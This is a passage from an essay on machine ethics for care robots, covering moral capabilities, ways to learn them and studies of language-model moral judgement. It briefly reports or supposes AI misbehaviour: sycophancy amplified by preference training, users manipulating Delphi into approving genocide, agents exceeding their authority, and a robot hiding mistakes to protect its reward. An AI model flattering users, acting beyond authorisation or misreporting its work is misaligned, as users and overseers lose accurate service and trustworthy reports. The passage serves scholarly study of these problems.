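In *Right from Wrong* (Brown Alumni Magazine, 2014), Malle said that building a single moral module into a robot would be a grave mistake. Wallach, Allen and Franklin likewise think that moral decisions mostly use the same mental processes as other decisions. Kuipers leaves open whether a robot should store moral knowledge separately from its other skills. If Malle and Wallach are right, much of what a care robot lacks isn't specifically moral. For example, a robot that can't tell whether someone is asleep or unconscious mainly needs better perception.

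All four accounts also treat hand-written rules as insufficient and give learning a large role. Researchers disagree more about how far people must be able to follow a machine's reasoning. Scheutz and his colleague Thomas Arnold want explicit, traceable decisions based on duties and consequences. Kuipers replies that they underestimate how complicated the world is and how much a robot would have to learn. Both points seem right, which makes the engineering harder because a robot needs to learn a lot and still be able to explain its decisions after someone gets hurt.

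### Nine capabilities and how to test them

The four accounts can be combined into one list of nine capabilities. The first is noticing the morally relevant facts among thousands that aren't. As a warning, Kuipers cites the film *Robot & Frank*, in which a care robot helps an old jewel thief return to burglary because it keeps him active and healthy. The robot plans well but doesn't treat theft as a drawback, and better planning can't make up for that omission. Testers could check for this capability with pairs of scenes that differ in one detail. The robot should respond differently to "close the door" if there is a hand in the door frame, but not if the wallpaper is new.

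Sophisticated ethical decision-making also requires inferring beliefs and intentions, because they affect what an action means. Malle and Scheutz describe a woman who takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying, which about 75% of people judge to be intentional. It is clearer that she meant to take it if she was homeless and needed a shirt, but it was an accident if she forgot to take it off in the fitting room. A robot that couldn't make such inferences might treat a patient who hides her pills like one who has dropped them. Psychologists test young children by moving an object while someone is out of the room and asking where that person will look for it. Testers could move the patient's pill box in the same way and check whether the robot tells her where it is before she starts looking.

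A robot also has to know which norms apply. A nurse may undress a patient in a bathroom but not in a corridor, and a visitor usually shouldn't do it in either. Malle and Scheutz think people can tell which norms apply from the place, the time, and the roles and relationships of those present. They describe norms as a flexible hierarchy, from concrete rules, such as not eating with your fingers, to broad values such as respect. A robot that couldn't adjust its norms might behave well in one home and offend people in the next. To test whether a robot can adjust, researchers can keep the action the same and vary the setting. They can also change a house rule and count how many reminders the robot needs.

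Predicting consequences means estimating what might happen and how likely each outcome is. A robot that considers only the most likely outcome will ignore a 5% chance that a patient falls. Testers can compare a robot's estimates with recorded or simulated events. When it puts the chance of a fall at 5%, falls should follow about 5% of the time. This test works less well for rare disasters, because an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of never happening in 10,000 trials.

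After a robot has predicted the consequences, it may still have to settle a conflict between norms, such as when telling a patient the truth would hurt her feelings. A robot that can't settle such conflicts will fail in the ways Vallor describes. Testers don't have agreed answers to the hardest conflicts, but they can detect some bad decisions. For example, a change of wording shouldn't change the robot's choice, and if a drug becomes more urgent and nothing else changes, the robot shouldn't become less willing to deliver it.

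A robot needs to act in time, because a good decision is useless after the patient has fallen. Kuipers notes that a formal medical decision analysis can involve listing possible outcomes, searching the literature for their probabilities and interviewing the patient about her values. A robot can't do this while the patient is slipping, though it could use such an analysis later to check what it did. It can also act early enough to avoid the dilemma, as a good driver does by slowing down when a ball bounces into the road. A test should therefore record when the robot first changed its behaviour as well as what it finally did.

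Explaining the choice lets other people find mistakes in it. Malle and Scheutz distinguish between reasons, which justify something the robot meant to do, and causes, which excuse an accident. "I woke you because the drug was urgent" is a reason, while "my wheel caught the rug" is a cause. If a robot can't explain its choice, its owner can't tell a good decision from a lucky one, and a false explanation is worse. Testers can check an explanation by changing the fact it mentions. If the robot would also have woken the patient for a vitamin pill, urgency wasn't its real reason.

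Blaming a robot is useful only if it learns from the correction and behaves differently afterwards. But a robot that learns carelessly may apply a correction too broadly. After a patient tells it not to come in while she is dressing, it might stop entering her room at all. Testers should therefore correct it once and then try situations where the correction applies and others where it doesn't. They should also check whom it learns from, because a patient's grandchild could teach it bad habits. If engineers copied what one robot had learned into others, as Dancy and Kuipers both suggest, they would copy its mistakes too.

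The last capability is recognising when to hand over to a person. The four accounts give this less attention than it deserves, although Kuipers says that robots shouldn't have more power than the trust they have earned. A robot that hands over too rarely will make decisions it isn't fit to make, but handing over too often will exhaust the nurses. Suppose a robot would get 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong if it made them all itself. If it hands over 100 at random, it will pass on about 5 of the 50. If it can recognise which decisions it is likely to get wrong, it might pass on 40 of the 50 and make only 10 mistakes in the 900 decisions it keeps. Testers can measure this ability by having the robot record what it would have done each time it called a nurse.

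### The care robot with a low battery

Vallor's example of the robot that must choose between delivering medicine and recharging shows how far a fixed rule can go. Suppose the robot is in the patient's bedroom and her medicine is in the kitchen. If it delivers the medicine now, there is a 20% chance that its battery will run out afterwards, on the way to its charger. It then couldn't call for help if she fell, and nobody is due to visit until the evening. The designers rate the harm of leaving her without this protection as 10, so delivering first has an expected harm of 0.2 × 10 = 2. Recharging first delays the medicine by an hour.

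| Medicine due | Harm if it delivers first | Harm if it recharges first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin pill | 2 | 0 | Recharge |
| Antibiotic | 2 | 0.5 | Recharge |
| Parkinson's drug | 2 | 4 | Deliver |

The figures are invented, but the rule behind them is general. The robot should deliver first if

h × t > p × F

where h is the harm per hour of delay, t the number of hours needed to recharge, p the chance of running flat and F the harm if it does. If the battery were weaker and p were 50%, the right-hand side would be 5, and even the Parkinson's drug should wait. A pharmacist can enter h for each drug in advance, and the robot can estimate p from its battery. A fixed rule can therefore deal with any degree of urgency, and people have made the moral judgement by choosing h and F. This is operational morality.

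The patient's statements can be harder to handle. Suppose the Parkinson's drug is due and she says, "I've already had it." Her daughter may have given it to her, or she may be remembering yesterday's dose, and a second dose could harm her. The designers could foresee this and add steps to the robot's rule, which would still be fixed. The robot would check the pill box. It shouldn't bring another pill if today's is missing, but if today's is still there, it could phone the daughter.

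Now suppose she says, "Please don't go. I feel faint." The formula still favours delivering the drug, because the urgency and the battery level haven't changed. But Parkinson's drugs can lower blood pressure, so another dose might make her worse. The designers chose the figure of 4 for patients who felt well. Nothing in the rule shows that it no longer fits, so the robot has to notice that her faintness is relevant to the medicine.

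The other capabilities now matter too. The robot has to infer whether the woman is ill or is lonely and wants company. It has to estimate the risks of staying, leaving and giving the drug, and decide whether her request, the doctor's schedule or the need for a working alarm should come first. It can't take long, because waiting drains the battery. It also has to tell her, in words she understands, why it isn't bringing her pill. If a nurse later explains that the woman had stood up too quickly, the robot should learn to ask about that next time, without learning to ignore faintness.

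Handing over to a person would usually be the best choice. "If the patient reports a new symptom, call a nurse" is another fixed rule, and a good one as long as a nurse answers. Malle gave a similar example to Brown University (2014), in which a cancer patient begs a medical robot for more morphine and the supervising doctor can't be reached. The fixed rule is not enough when the patient's words change which facts matter, the designers haven't foreseen this, and nobody can take over in time. A cautious default, such as staying with the patient and calling an ambulance, may still be safer than relying on a robot with poor judgement.

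Such moments could be rare for one robot but common across a company's fleet. Suppose a robot has a low battery at medicine time once a month. On 1 in 20 of those occasions the patient says something the rules don't cover, and on 1 in 10 nobody answers the robot's call. If these chances are independent, all three things would happen together about once in 17 years for one robot, but about 500 times a month across a fleet of 100,000.

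### Does the robot need emotions?

Some writers think a moral robot must be able to feel other people's pain. Malle and Scheutz reply that feeling someone's pain isn't enough, because a person can feel it and still behave badly. They add that if a robot reliably reduced pain by paying careful attention to how people were doing, few would insist that it wasn't acting morally. They also cite research on psychopaths to argue that people can make moral judgements with very little emotion.

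A psychopath may know that an act is wrong and do it anyway, so emotion may matter more for acting well than for judging well. Engineers could try to design a robot to act on its judgements without relying on emotion, but they would still need evidence that this works outside the laboratory.

Emotion may also direct attention. People can't check every fact around them for relevance, and fear or concern helps them pick out the few that matter. Vallor mentions that a machine might need synthetic emotions for this, and warns that building them could be wrong if the machine could then suffer. But directing attention doesn't obviously require suffering, since a robot could give the word "faint" a high priority without feeling afraid.

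Showing emotion raises a separate problem. Malle and Scheutz think people would be upset by a robot that coldly assigned blame to a man for hitting a child in the face. Wallach warns that robots shouldn't pretend to have empathy when they can't feel what others feel. A robot could satisfy both by treating the matter as serious in its words and actions, without claiming to be sad. For example, telling a patient "This could be serious, so I'm calling a nurse" would be honest and wouldn't sound indifferent.

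### Does it need consciousness?

In 2016 Wallach told Shelton that machines could take moral considerations into account in very limited contexts. But he said that making explicit moral judgements in many contexts depends on fully understanding the situation, which would require consciousness and other capabilities nobody yet knew how to build.

"Consciousness" can mean two things here. A state is access conscious if its content is available to memory, reasoning and other parts of the mind. It is phenomenally conscious if there is something it feels like to be in that state. A robot whose heat sensor sends a warning to its planning software has something like access consciousness. It would also have phenomenal consciousness if it felt pain from the heat.

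Wallach's earlier work with Allen and the computer scientist Stan Franklin was mostly about what consciousness does. They used Franklin's model of the mind, LIDA, which is based on the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory that consciousness works like a broadcast. Many small unconscious processes search the current situation for particular features. Those that find related features form coalitions, which compete for attention. The model broadcasts the winning coalition's information to the whole system, which then selects an action. This cycle repeats five to ten times a second. In the bedroom, one process might detect the patient's pale face and another the word "faint", and together they could win attention over the low battery.

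A computer could run this procedure without feeling anything. If Wallach meant this kind of consciousness in 2016, many of his apparent opponents would agree with him. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness but denies that it needs phenomenal consciousness. She argues that an agent can act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality without feeling anything.

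Semler argues that an entity could have the beliefs, desires and intentions needed for action without phenomenal consciousness. She notes that drivers brake and steer without being aware of every movement. A teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard, although this desire has no particular feeling. The most popular theories of belief don't require feelings, and some moral concepts, such as equality, don't seem to depend on them either.

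Pain is a harder case for her view, since someone who has never felt it may not fully understand why it matters. But a surgeon born unable to feel pain could still learn when her patients need an anaesthetic. She might make more mistakes than her colleagues, and hospitals could test whether she does.

Other philosophers think phenomenal consciousness is essential. Himma argues in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can experience states such as pride and shame. Steve Torrance holds that moral agency requires a form of empathy that depends on sentience, and that only living organisms can be sentient. Himma's argument is mainly about accountability, so he could accept Kuipers's view that robots can follow social norms without being true moral agents.

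The two sides would accept different evidence. Someone who holds the functional view should be persuaded by good decisions in many unfamiliar situations, along with explanations that hold up when tested by changing the facts they cite. She should have doubts if machines with all nine capabilities kept failing at one kind of problem, such as comforting the bereaved, even with more data and better models.

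Himma would want evidence that the machine could feel something like shame, so good performance wouldn't be enough for him. Torrance would presumably reject any evidence from a machine that wasn't alive. Wallach's claim is easier to test, because he predicted what machines could do without consciousness. A machine that judged well across many contexts would be evidence against his claim if everyone agreed that it wasn't conscious. But someone who shared his view could take the same success as a sign that the machine had become conscious, and researchers have no agreed test for consciousness.

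## Can machines learn these capabilities?

Machines have learned to give moral verdicts that people often rate as highly as other people's. They are less reliable at picking out what matters in a messy situation, and a machine that answers moral questions well may still behave badly. In a 2020 survey, Tolmeijer and colleagues counted 48 machines with some form of ethics in their programming. To teach machines ethics, researchers have used labelled cases, records of people's behaviour and, most recently, enormous amounts of text. Much of this work relies on the same formula for the chance that people will choose one option over another, which is useful even though people can choose badly.

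### Learning from labelled cases

Vincent Conitzer's group at Duke University wanted a general method, so that engineers wouldn't have to write new moral rules for every application. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues suggest describing each situation by its morally relevant features, asking people which action is right, and training a program to predict their answers. For a kidney transplant, the features might include how urgently a patient needs the organ and how likely her body is to reject it.

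Suppose a care robot has to decide whether to tell a woman's daughter that her mother has missed a dose. The designers describe each case by how dangerous the missed dose is (from 0 to 2), whether the mother has asked for privacy, and whether the daughter is her official carer. The program then calculates

score = 2 × danger − 3 × privacy + 1.5 × carer − 1

and turns the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), that telling the daughter is right. Training sets the four numbers in the formula so that the probabilities fit people's verdicts as closely as possible. The figures here are invented.

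| Missed drug | Danger | Privacy | Carer | Most people's verdict | Program's probability for telling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin | 0 | 1 | 0 | Don't tell | 2% |
| Heart drug | 2 | 0 | 1 | Tell | 99% |
| Antibiotic | 1 | 1 | 1 | Don't tell | 38% |
| Heart drug | 2 | 1 | 1 | (new case) | 82% |

Nobody gave the program a verdict for the last case, so it has generalised. But if the daughter has been stealing her mother's money, most people would probably change their minds about telling her. The program would still give 82%, because it always gives the same answer to cases with the same features, and none of its features covers theft.

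Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with a version of the trolley problem in which a train will kill one person unless someone diverts it towards another. If the program's description covers only who gets hurt, the two options are identical, yet many people think it is wrong to divert the train. The researchers suggest labelling one option as passive. Such fixes depend on someone noticing what the description leaves out.

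Conitzer and colleagues suggest that combining many people's views may cancel out individual mistakes, in reply to the common worry that a program trained on human verdicts can never be morally better than people. If five people each judge correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. This doesn't work for a prejudice that most of the five share, because their errors are then no longer independent.

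### A learned ranking inside a fixed rule

The Duke group tried its approach on kidney exchanges, which serve patients whose willing donors aren't a match for them. If Ann's donor matches Ben and Ben's donor matches Ann, they can swap donors, and longer cycles are possible. Exchanges in several countries already use algorithms to find these swaps.

For *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues first asked 100 people which facts about patients should and shouldn't count. Age came up most often, though the question had used it as an example, followed by health-related behaviour and general health. The researchers used these three factors to create eight fictional patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. Another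 289 people then decided who should get a single kidney in each of the 28 possible pairings. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94% of the time, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission won 6.4% of the time.

A standard statistical model turned these choices into a score p for each patient. According to the model, the chance that someone prefers patient i to patient j is

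P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The most popular patient had a score of 1, and the same patient with cancer had a score of 0.236, so the model predicts that 81% of people would choose the one without cancer. Freedman and colleagues warn that a score about four times as high doesn't make her life four times as important. The score measures how often people prefer a patient, not how strongly. If everyone preferred her only very slightly, her score would still be enormously higher than the other patient's.

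They therefore used the scores only inside a fixed rule:

1. The algorithm ignores the scores and finds the largest possible number of transplants.
2. It searches again, considering only solutions with at least that many transplants, and picks the one with the highest total score.

This hybrid design combines a stated principle with learned preferences, and the principle takes priority. The scores therefore cannot lead the algorithm to save one high-scoring patient instead of two low-scoring ones.

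Using the scores to break ties had a large effect on who found a match in simulations of five years of matching. About 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. Without them, every type of patient had roughly the same chance, but with them the most popular type found a match nearly twice as often as the least popular. Almost all of the difference was among pairs with blood types that are hard to match. The exact scores hardly mattered, since the results changed very little when the researchers replaced them with almost equal numbers in the same order.

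The fixed rule is also a moral choice, since it puts the number of transplants above everything else, including how long each patient is likely to live. Freedman and colleagues didn't recommend using their scores on real patients, and said that doctors, patients and donors should help decide what counts. People had also given the algorithm all the relevant facts, such as whether a patient drank heavily, which a robot would usually have to work out for itself.

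### Inferring values from behaviour

Asking people for verdicts takes time, and they may not do what they say is right. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from what they do. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave it a form that researchers still use, in which better-rewarded behaviour is exponentially more likely. For a choice between actions a and b,

P(a) = e^(βR(a)) / (e^(βR(a)) + e^(βR(b)))

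R is the reward the person gets from each action, including anything she cares about, and β measures how carefully she chooses. If β is 0, she chooses at random. If it is very large, she almost always takes the better action. (With β at 1 and e^R in place of p, this is the formula from the kidney study.)

Suppose a patient refuses her pill, and a nurse can either come back later or press her to take it. If coming back has a reward of 2, pressing has a reward of 1 and β is 1, the nurse will come back 73% of the time. Each extra point of reward multiplies an option's odds by about 2.7.

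A learning program works backwards from the nurse's choices to the rewards behind them. If recordings show that she came back in 90 cases out of 100, the odds were 9 to 1, so the gap between the rewards is the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. Many pairs of rewards have this gap, such as 2.2 and 0 or 12.2 and 10, but a robot copying her should act the same way whichever pair is correct.

The assumption about carefulness matters more. A second nurse who came back 60 times out of 100 has a gap of only 0.4 if β is 1. She may care less about pressuring patients, or she may care just as much but choose less carefully because she is overworked. A program that gave both nurses the same β would estimate that the first cares more than five times as much. If the second nurse is actually overworked and the program averaged their values, it would give hers too little influence.

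As with the drivers who slow down outside schools, the recordings don't show why the nurse comes back. She may respect the patient's refusal, or she may dislike arguments. Coming back is better for either reason, so any split of the 2.2 points between the two fits the recordings. Suppose the robot could hide the pill in a yoghurt. That would avoid an argument but override the refusal, whereas asking again openly would respect the patient but risk an argument. The table shows what the formula predicts for each explanation.

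| What the nurse cares about | Value of respect | Value of avoiding arguments | Chance of asking openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | 2.2 | 0 | 90% |
| Avoiding arguments | 0 | 2.2 | 10% |
| Both equally | 1.1 | 1.1 | 50% |

All three explanations fit the recordings perfectly, so the robot could end up either deceiving patients or being honest with them. Recordings of nurses who had the chance to hide a pill would help, but the designers would have to think of collecting them.

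Even unlimited recordings wouldn't solve the problem completely. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that we can't work out from behaviour alone both what people want and how well they pursue it. The nurse's behaviour fits someone who wants to respect patients and is good at it. In principle it also fits someone who wants to bully them and reliably does the opposite of what she wants. We reject the second explanation because of what we already assume about people. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that a general preference for simple explanations isn't enough to rule out such alternatives. So somebody has to supply the theory of human error that Russell's machine would need.

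### Learning virtue from exemplars

Since ordinary people often behave badly, a designer might train the machine on admirable people instead, as Vallor suggested. In 2019 Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu, Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues worked out part of this idea in formal logic, though they called the work embryonic. Their machine treats a person as an exemplar once it has classed enough of her actions as admirable. It then looks for what she does in similar situations and adopts the pattern as its own trait.

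In their formalisation, an action is admirable if its results are good by a measure the machine already has. The machine therefore needs some idea of goodness before it can choose its teachers, and a badly chosen measure would lead it to admire the wrong people. Designers could pick the exemplars themselves, but the machine would still have to work out which trait to copy. If a good nurse lets a dying man's brother stay after visiting hours, the trait might be compassion or disregard for the rules about visitors. The example of the nurse and the pill raises the same difficulty, and learning from exemplars doesn't remove it.

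### Language models and the Delphi experiment

In 2017, Conitzer and colleagues thought programs couldn't yet work from moral problems described in ordinary language, so people would have to translate each problem into features. Language models removed this obstacle within a few years.

A large language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text. It can better predict how a story about a broken promise continues if it has learned that the person who was promised something will probably be hurt and that other characters may blame whoever broke the promise. Training on advice columns, novels, court judgments and online arguments therefore teaches a model a great deal about what people call right and wrong, without anyone listing the relevant features. But the text includes bad advice as well as good.

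Developers then use human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)))

This is the same formula. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. As with the kidneys, the scores reflect what people prefer. Suppose that 60% of the time, people prefer an answer that takes their side to an equally good one that doesn't. The reward model will score the flattering answer slightly higher, and because reinforcement learning favours the higher score, the trained model may flatter far more than 60% of the time. Developers usually reduce this effect by penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

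The best-known early attempt to train a language model specifically on moral judgement was Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in 2021. Its designers trained it on about 1.7 million human judgements of everyday situations. It could tell that helping a friend is good and that helping a friend spread fake news is not. The team reported that people agreed with about 92% of its judgements. But members of the public soon got Delphi to approve of genocide by adding that it would make everybody happy.

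A score of 92 per cent would be good for a program that predicts opinions. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) compare such a program to one that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematics questions. The mathematics program would reproduce popular mistakes, such as the belief that dividing a number always makes it smaller, so nobody would call it good at mathematics.

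### Do the verdicts change when they should?

General-purpose chatbots have since overtaken Delphi. UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham publication, quotes the philosopher Joshua May on studies in which many people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the *New York Times*'s ethics columnist. May and researchers from Google DeepMind argued in *Nature* in 2026 that such results don't establish moral competence. They distinguish performance (producing appropriate answers) from competence (producing them because of the morally relevant considerations).

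They propose varying the facts of a case one at a time. A model's verdict on lying to your spouse should change if the lie hides a surprise party, but not if the lie moves from Monday to Tuesday. The questions also have to be new, because models have probably trained on the standard ones and on what people wrote about them.

Models sometimes change their verdicts when nothing relevant has changed. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They had one model rewrite the posts in 11 ways, then asked four others, from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, who was at fault. The possible verdicts were the narrator, the other person, everyone, no one, or not enough information.

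Small edits, such as changing the weather or adding a pointless detail, changed 7.5% of verdicts. Most of these changes were probably due to chance, since the models' verdicts also changed in 4% to 13% of cases when the researchers repeated the same question. Retelling the same events in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's usual expressions, changed 24.3% of verdicts. Verdicts that blamed nobody were the most likely to change.

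The form of the question mattered even more. The researchers retested some of the cases with changes such as asking for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it. Across two versions that offered the same set of verdicts, the models gave the same answer only 67.6% of the time. When an open-ended version was added, all three answers matched in 35.7% of cases. These figures probably overstate the problem a little. The test used equal numbers of each main verdict, so it likely included a larger share of cases where the verdict changes easily than the forum does. Sorting open answers into verdicts is also hard, and two people who tried it agreed only 66% of the time.

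People's moral judgements depend on wording too, as Conitzer and colleagues point out. They say a machine should copy this weakness if it is meant to predict human judgements, and avoid it if it is meant to make coherent ones. A care robot would need to avoid it, because a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on how well her daughter describes the situation.

Models can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping the same verdict when the facts have changed. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a test in which researchers changed the meaning of 30 short scenarios by altering a few words or even a single letter. In one, cutting off an elder's beard to shame him became cutting it off to shave him. In another, a person who always pays off debts before buying things for himself became one who pays them off before buying food for his children. In the debt scenario,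 people's average moral rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32 after the change, while the rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rose slightly, from 3.70 to 3.81.

GPT-4o-mini is an old, cheap model, and newer ones may well take the hungry children into account. But the result shows why a model's agreement with people on familiar cases is weak evidence that it will agree with them on unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o-mini and the human participants both approved of the person who paid his debts first, and they differed only when the researchers changed what he was neglecting.

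### Finding what matters

Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments that separate judging a case from noticing what matters in it. In the first, six language models and some members of the public answered questions about 12 moral scenarios from earlier research. They had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs, without a list of correct answers.

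None of the six models did worse than the public on any of the five tasks, and four did better at identifying the relevant features. Their lead was modest, since the result for the best of them, GPT-4o, means that people would prefer its list of features to the human one about 58% of the time.

For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new scenarios from unpublished material, took out morally loaded language and left in irrelevant details. Three models did worse than the public at identifying the relevant features. Two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's model, had beaten the public on the old scenarios. People would prefer Claude's list of features to the human one only about 41% of the time. The other three did about as well as the public. All six did about as well as people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions.

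The old scenarios may have been in the models' training data, and they made the important facts obvious, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the change. The comparison also favoured the humans, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each scenario but used each model's first answer. All the models now have successors. Still, the second experiment is closer to what a robot would face.

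Kilov and colleagues' second experiment also included moral philosophers, who did no better than the rest of the public. Philosophical training may not help with everyday conflicts, or the people comparing the answers may have been unable to recognise the better ones. The second possibility would also be a problem for human feedback, which relies on the same kind of comparison.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveys 69 papers that tested the moral abilities of language models between 2020 and mid-2025. Almost all the tests gave the model a case with the important facts already picked out, which the survey compares to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the rest. Only three papers tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. A third of the 69 looked at how models weigh the relevant facts, but none checked whether the reasons a model gave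 were what had led to its verdict.

Only five of the 69 papers used anything other than text. This reflects the fact that the broadest moral abilities appeared first in systems without bodies, which the argument from perception didn't predict. Chatbots can discuss medical consent, inheritance disputes and white lies, while the home robots of 2026 are learning to put toys in a basket. There is far more text about moral conflicts than there are recordings of robots dealing with them. And when a woman tells a chatbot that her mother keeps refusing her pills, she has already noticed the problem. A robot in the mother's bedroom has to notice it from camera images, and the leading models of 2025 were much worse at recognising danger in videos than in written scenes.

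### Whose morality do they learn?

Most tests of language models' moral judgement assume that there is a right answer. Snoswell and colleagues found that 75% of the papers they reviewed compared a model's verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of online workers or experts. About 71% built their cases on an established theory, and nearly all the theories came from Western philosophy and psychology. The exceptions included one test based on ancient Sanskrit tales and another based on Chinese traditions and present-day norms.

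A model with a high score on such tests could do badly in a home where people expect adult children to help decide about their parents' treatment. It might put too much weight on the patient's privacy and leave her family out. According to UAB Reporter, May and his co-authors don't think a clever test can solve this problem, and they suggest a worldwide effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

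Conitzer and colleagues suggested modelling different people's moral views and letting the models vote. This can fail even when every voter is reasonable. Suppose a care home has three equally large groups of residents. One ranks privacy first, then safety, then independence. Another ranks safety first, then independence, then privacy. The third ranks independence first, then privacy, then safety. Two-thirds of the residents put privacy above safety, two-thirds put safety above independence, and two-thirds put independence above privacy. The majority's ranking is circular, so a robot that followed it would have no top priority.

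Snoswell and colleagues prefer a machine that users can steer towards their own values, as long as its verdicts stay within what reasonable people could accept. Only 13 of the papers tested anything like this. A steerable care robot could adapt to each resident, which avoids putting private matters to a vote, but it doesn't help when two residents who share a room want different things. Someone also has to set the limits, or a bad-tempered relative could make the robot ignore the resident.

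### From good answers to good behaviour

Snoswell and colleagues write that language models understand morality far better than they act on it, and that how well a model understands morality doesn't predict how well it behaves. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that software agents running on their models had gone beyond what they were authorised to do.

The gap exists partly because nobody asks the moral question while the machine is working. Suppose a model gives the right verdict 95% of the time when asked directly, but notices only 60% of the moral problems that arise during a long task. Even if it always acts on its verdicts, it will handle only 57% of the problems correctly. Training can widen the gap, because developers often reward an agent for finishing its task. An agent told to free up space on a computer might delete the only copy of someone's family photographs and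 still receive the full reward, although the same model would say this was wrong if asked.

Some robots use separate models for reasoning and movement. The reasoning model may correctly predict that a hot pan can burn a child, but that prediction helps only if it affects the motor commands in time.

Few studies test these capabilities, because it is much easier to ask a model questions than to set up situations in which it must act. *Think Before You Lie* (2026), for example, examines whether models recommend deception as the consequences of honesty get worse, and links reasoning with greater honesty. The paper acknowledges that a recommendation doesn't show what a model would do under stress. A robot could recommend telling a patient about a missed dose and still omit it from its own report if it had learned that reporting mistakes lowers its reward.

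Snoswell and colleagues also see an opportunity in the gap. Checking an answer is usually easier than producing one, so a model that recognises good moral reasoning could supply the rewards for training another model to reason, and eventually act, morally. This might work, but any bias in the first model's judgement would become part of the second model's training.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) gives some early evidence of this difficulty. The researchers trained a language model on moral arguments, with rewards that came from the model itself. After training, the model changed its verdict on 6.6% of highly ambiguous dilemmas when they swapped the order of the two options, down from 14.3%. But it was hardly any better at forming an independent view. When the researchers presented the same conflict from each person's side, the trained model sided with whoever was telling the story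 in 44.0% of cases, down from 45.3%.

Putting four well-chosen examples in the instructions worked better than the training. With those examples, the original model changed its verdict with the order of the options in only 2.1% of cases and sided with both storytellers in 26.8%. Arbitrary examples also made its verdicts steadier, but it still sided with both storytellers 48.8% of the time, so the full improvement depended on people choosing the right examples.

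## Do robots need moral judgement at all?

Most machine ethicists assume that some robots will have to judge right and wrong for themselves. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018), the best-known criticism of this assumption, examines the reasons machine ethicists had offered for making such robots and rejects all of them. The criticism applies to any robot that reasons morally about more than safety without a person's help at the time.

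In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Poulsen, Byford and colleagues replied to each reason in turn. The contributors, including the Andersons and the roboticist Alan Winfield, wrote separately and often disagreed, and some sided with the critics. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan argued more fully for building such machines for some settings but not others.

### The reasons for building moral machines

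A machine can work among sick people without making moral decisions about them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins make this point in response to machine ethicists who had written that moral machines were inevitable because robots were moving into hospitals and armies. People train a therapy dog to be gentle with care home residents, and nobody expects the dog to reason about ethics. A program called Corti listens to emergency calls and warns the operator if the caller's breathing and speech suggest a heart attack, but the operator decides what to do.

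Fabio Fossa, a philosopher who contributed to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, thinks Corti is a poor counterexample because a person still finishes the job. If engineers automated the whole emergency service, they would also hand the operator's moral role to the machine. Another contributor, the philosopher Alejandro Rosas, gives a reason to doubt that the machine would then need moral reasoning. Once Corti could recognise a heart attack as reliably as a person, it could send an ambulance under a simple rule. It would need more than that rule if there were twelve callers and only ten ambulances, though a health service could set the order of priority beforehand.

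The critics have won this argument. Winfield agrees with them outright. The Andersons say only that machines whose actions matter ethically are coming, and that they might keep a person in charge where the ethics is disputed.

The argument from harm is harder to settle. Robots can hurt people, so Matthias Scheutz concluded that engineers must build robots able to recognise and resolve moral situations. van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that people have always dealt with dangerous machines by adding safety features or limiting where they are used. Lawnmowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and people keep chainsaws away from small children. If the aim is to prevent injuries, they say, engineers should call the result a safe robot, because calling it "moral" encourages people to believe that it cares about them.

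Fossa gives a good counterexample. A patient who is too weak to feed herself but thinks clearly decides to stop eating. Her robot goes on feeding her, gently and without injuring her. The robot is safe, but it arguably acts wrongly. The Andersons describe the reverse case, in which a robot looking after a small child rightly knocks him over to stop him running in front of a car. Formosa and Ryan add that a robot designed only to avoid doing damage won't pull anyone out of a river, and that a robot nurse without enough medicine for everyone can't keep every patient safe.

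These cases show that designers have to think about more than safety, but not that the robot has to. A designer could write a rule that if someone refuses food, the robot stops feeding them and calls a nurse. Winfield and colleagues reply to the critics that an ethical robot embodies its designers' good intentions, but the guard on a lawnmower also does this without making moral judgements.

The argument over whether to call this work ethics or safety matters less than it did. The critics would presumably approve of the name "semantic safety", but Google DeepMind's work under that name looks a lot like machine ethics.

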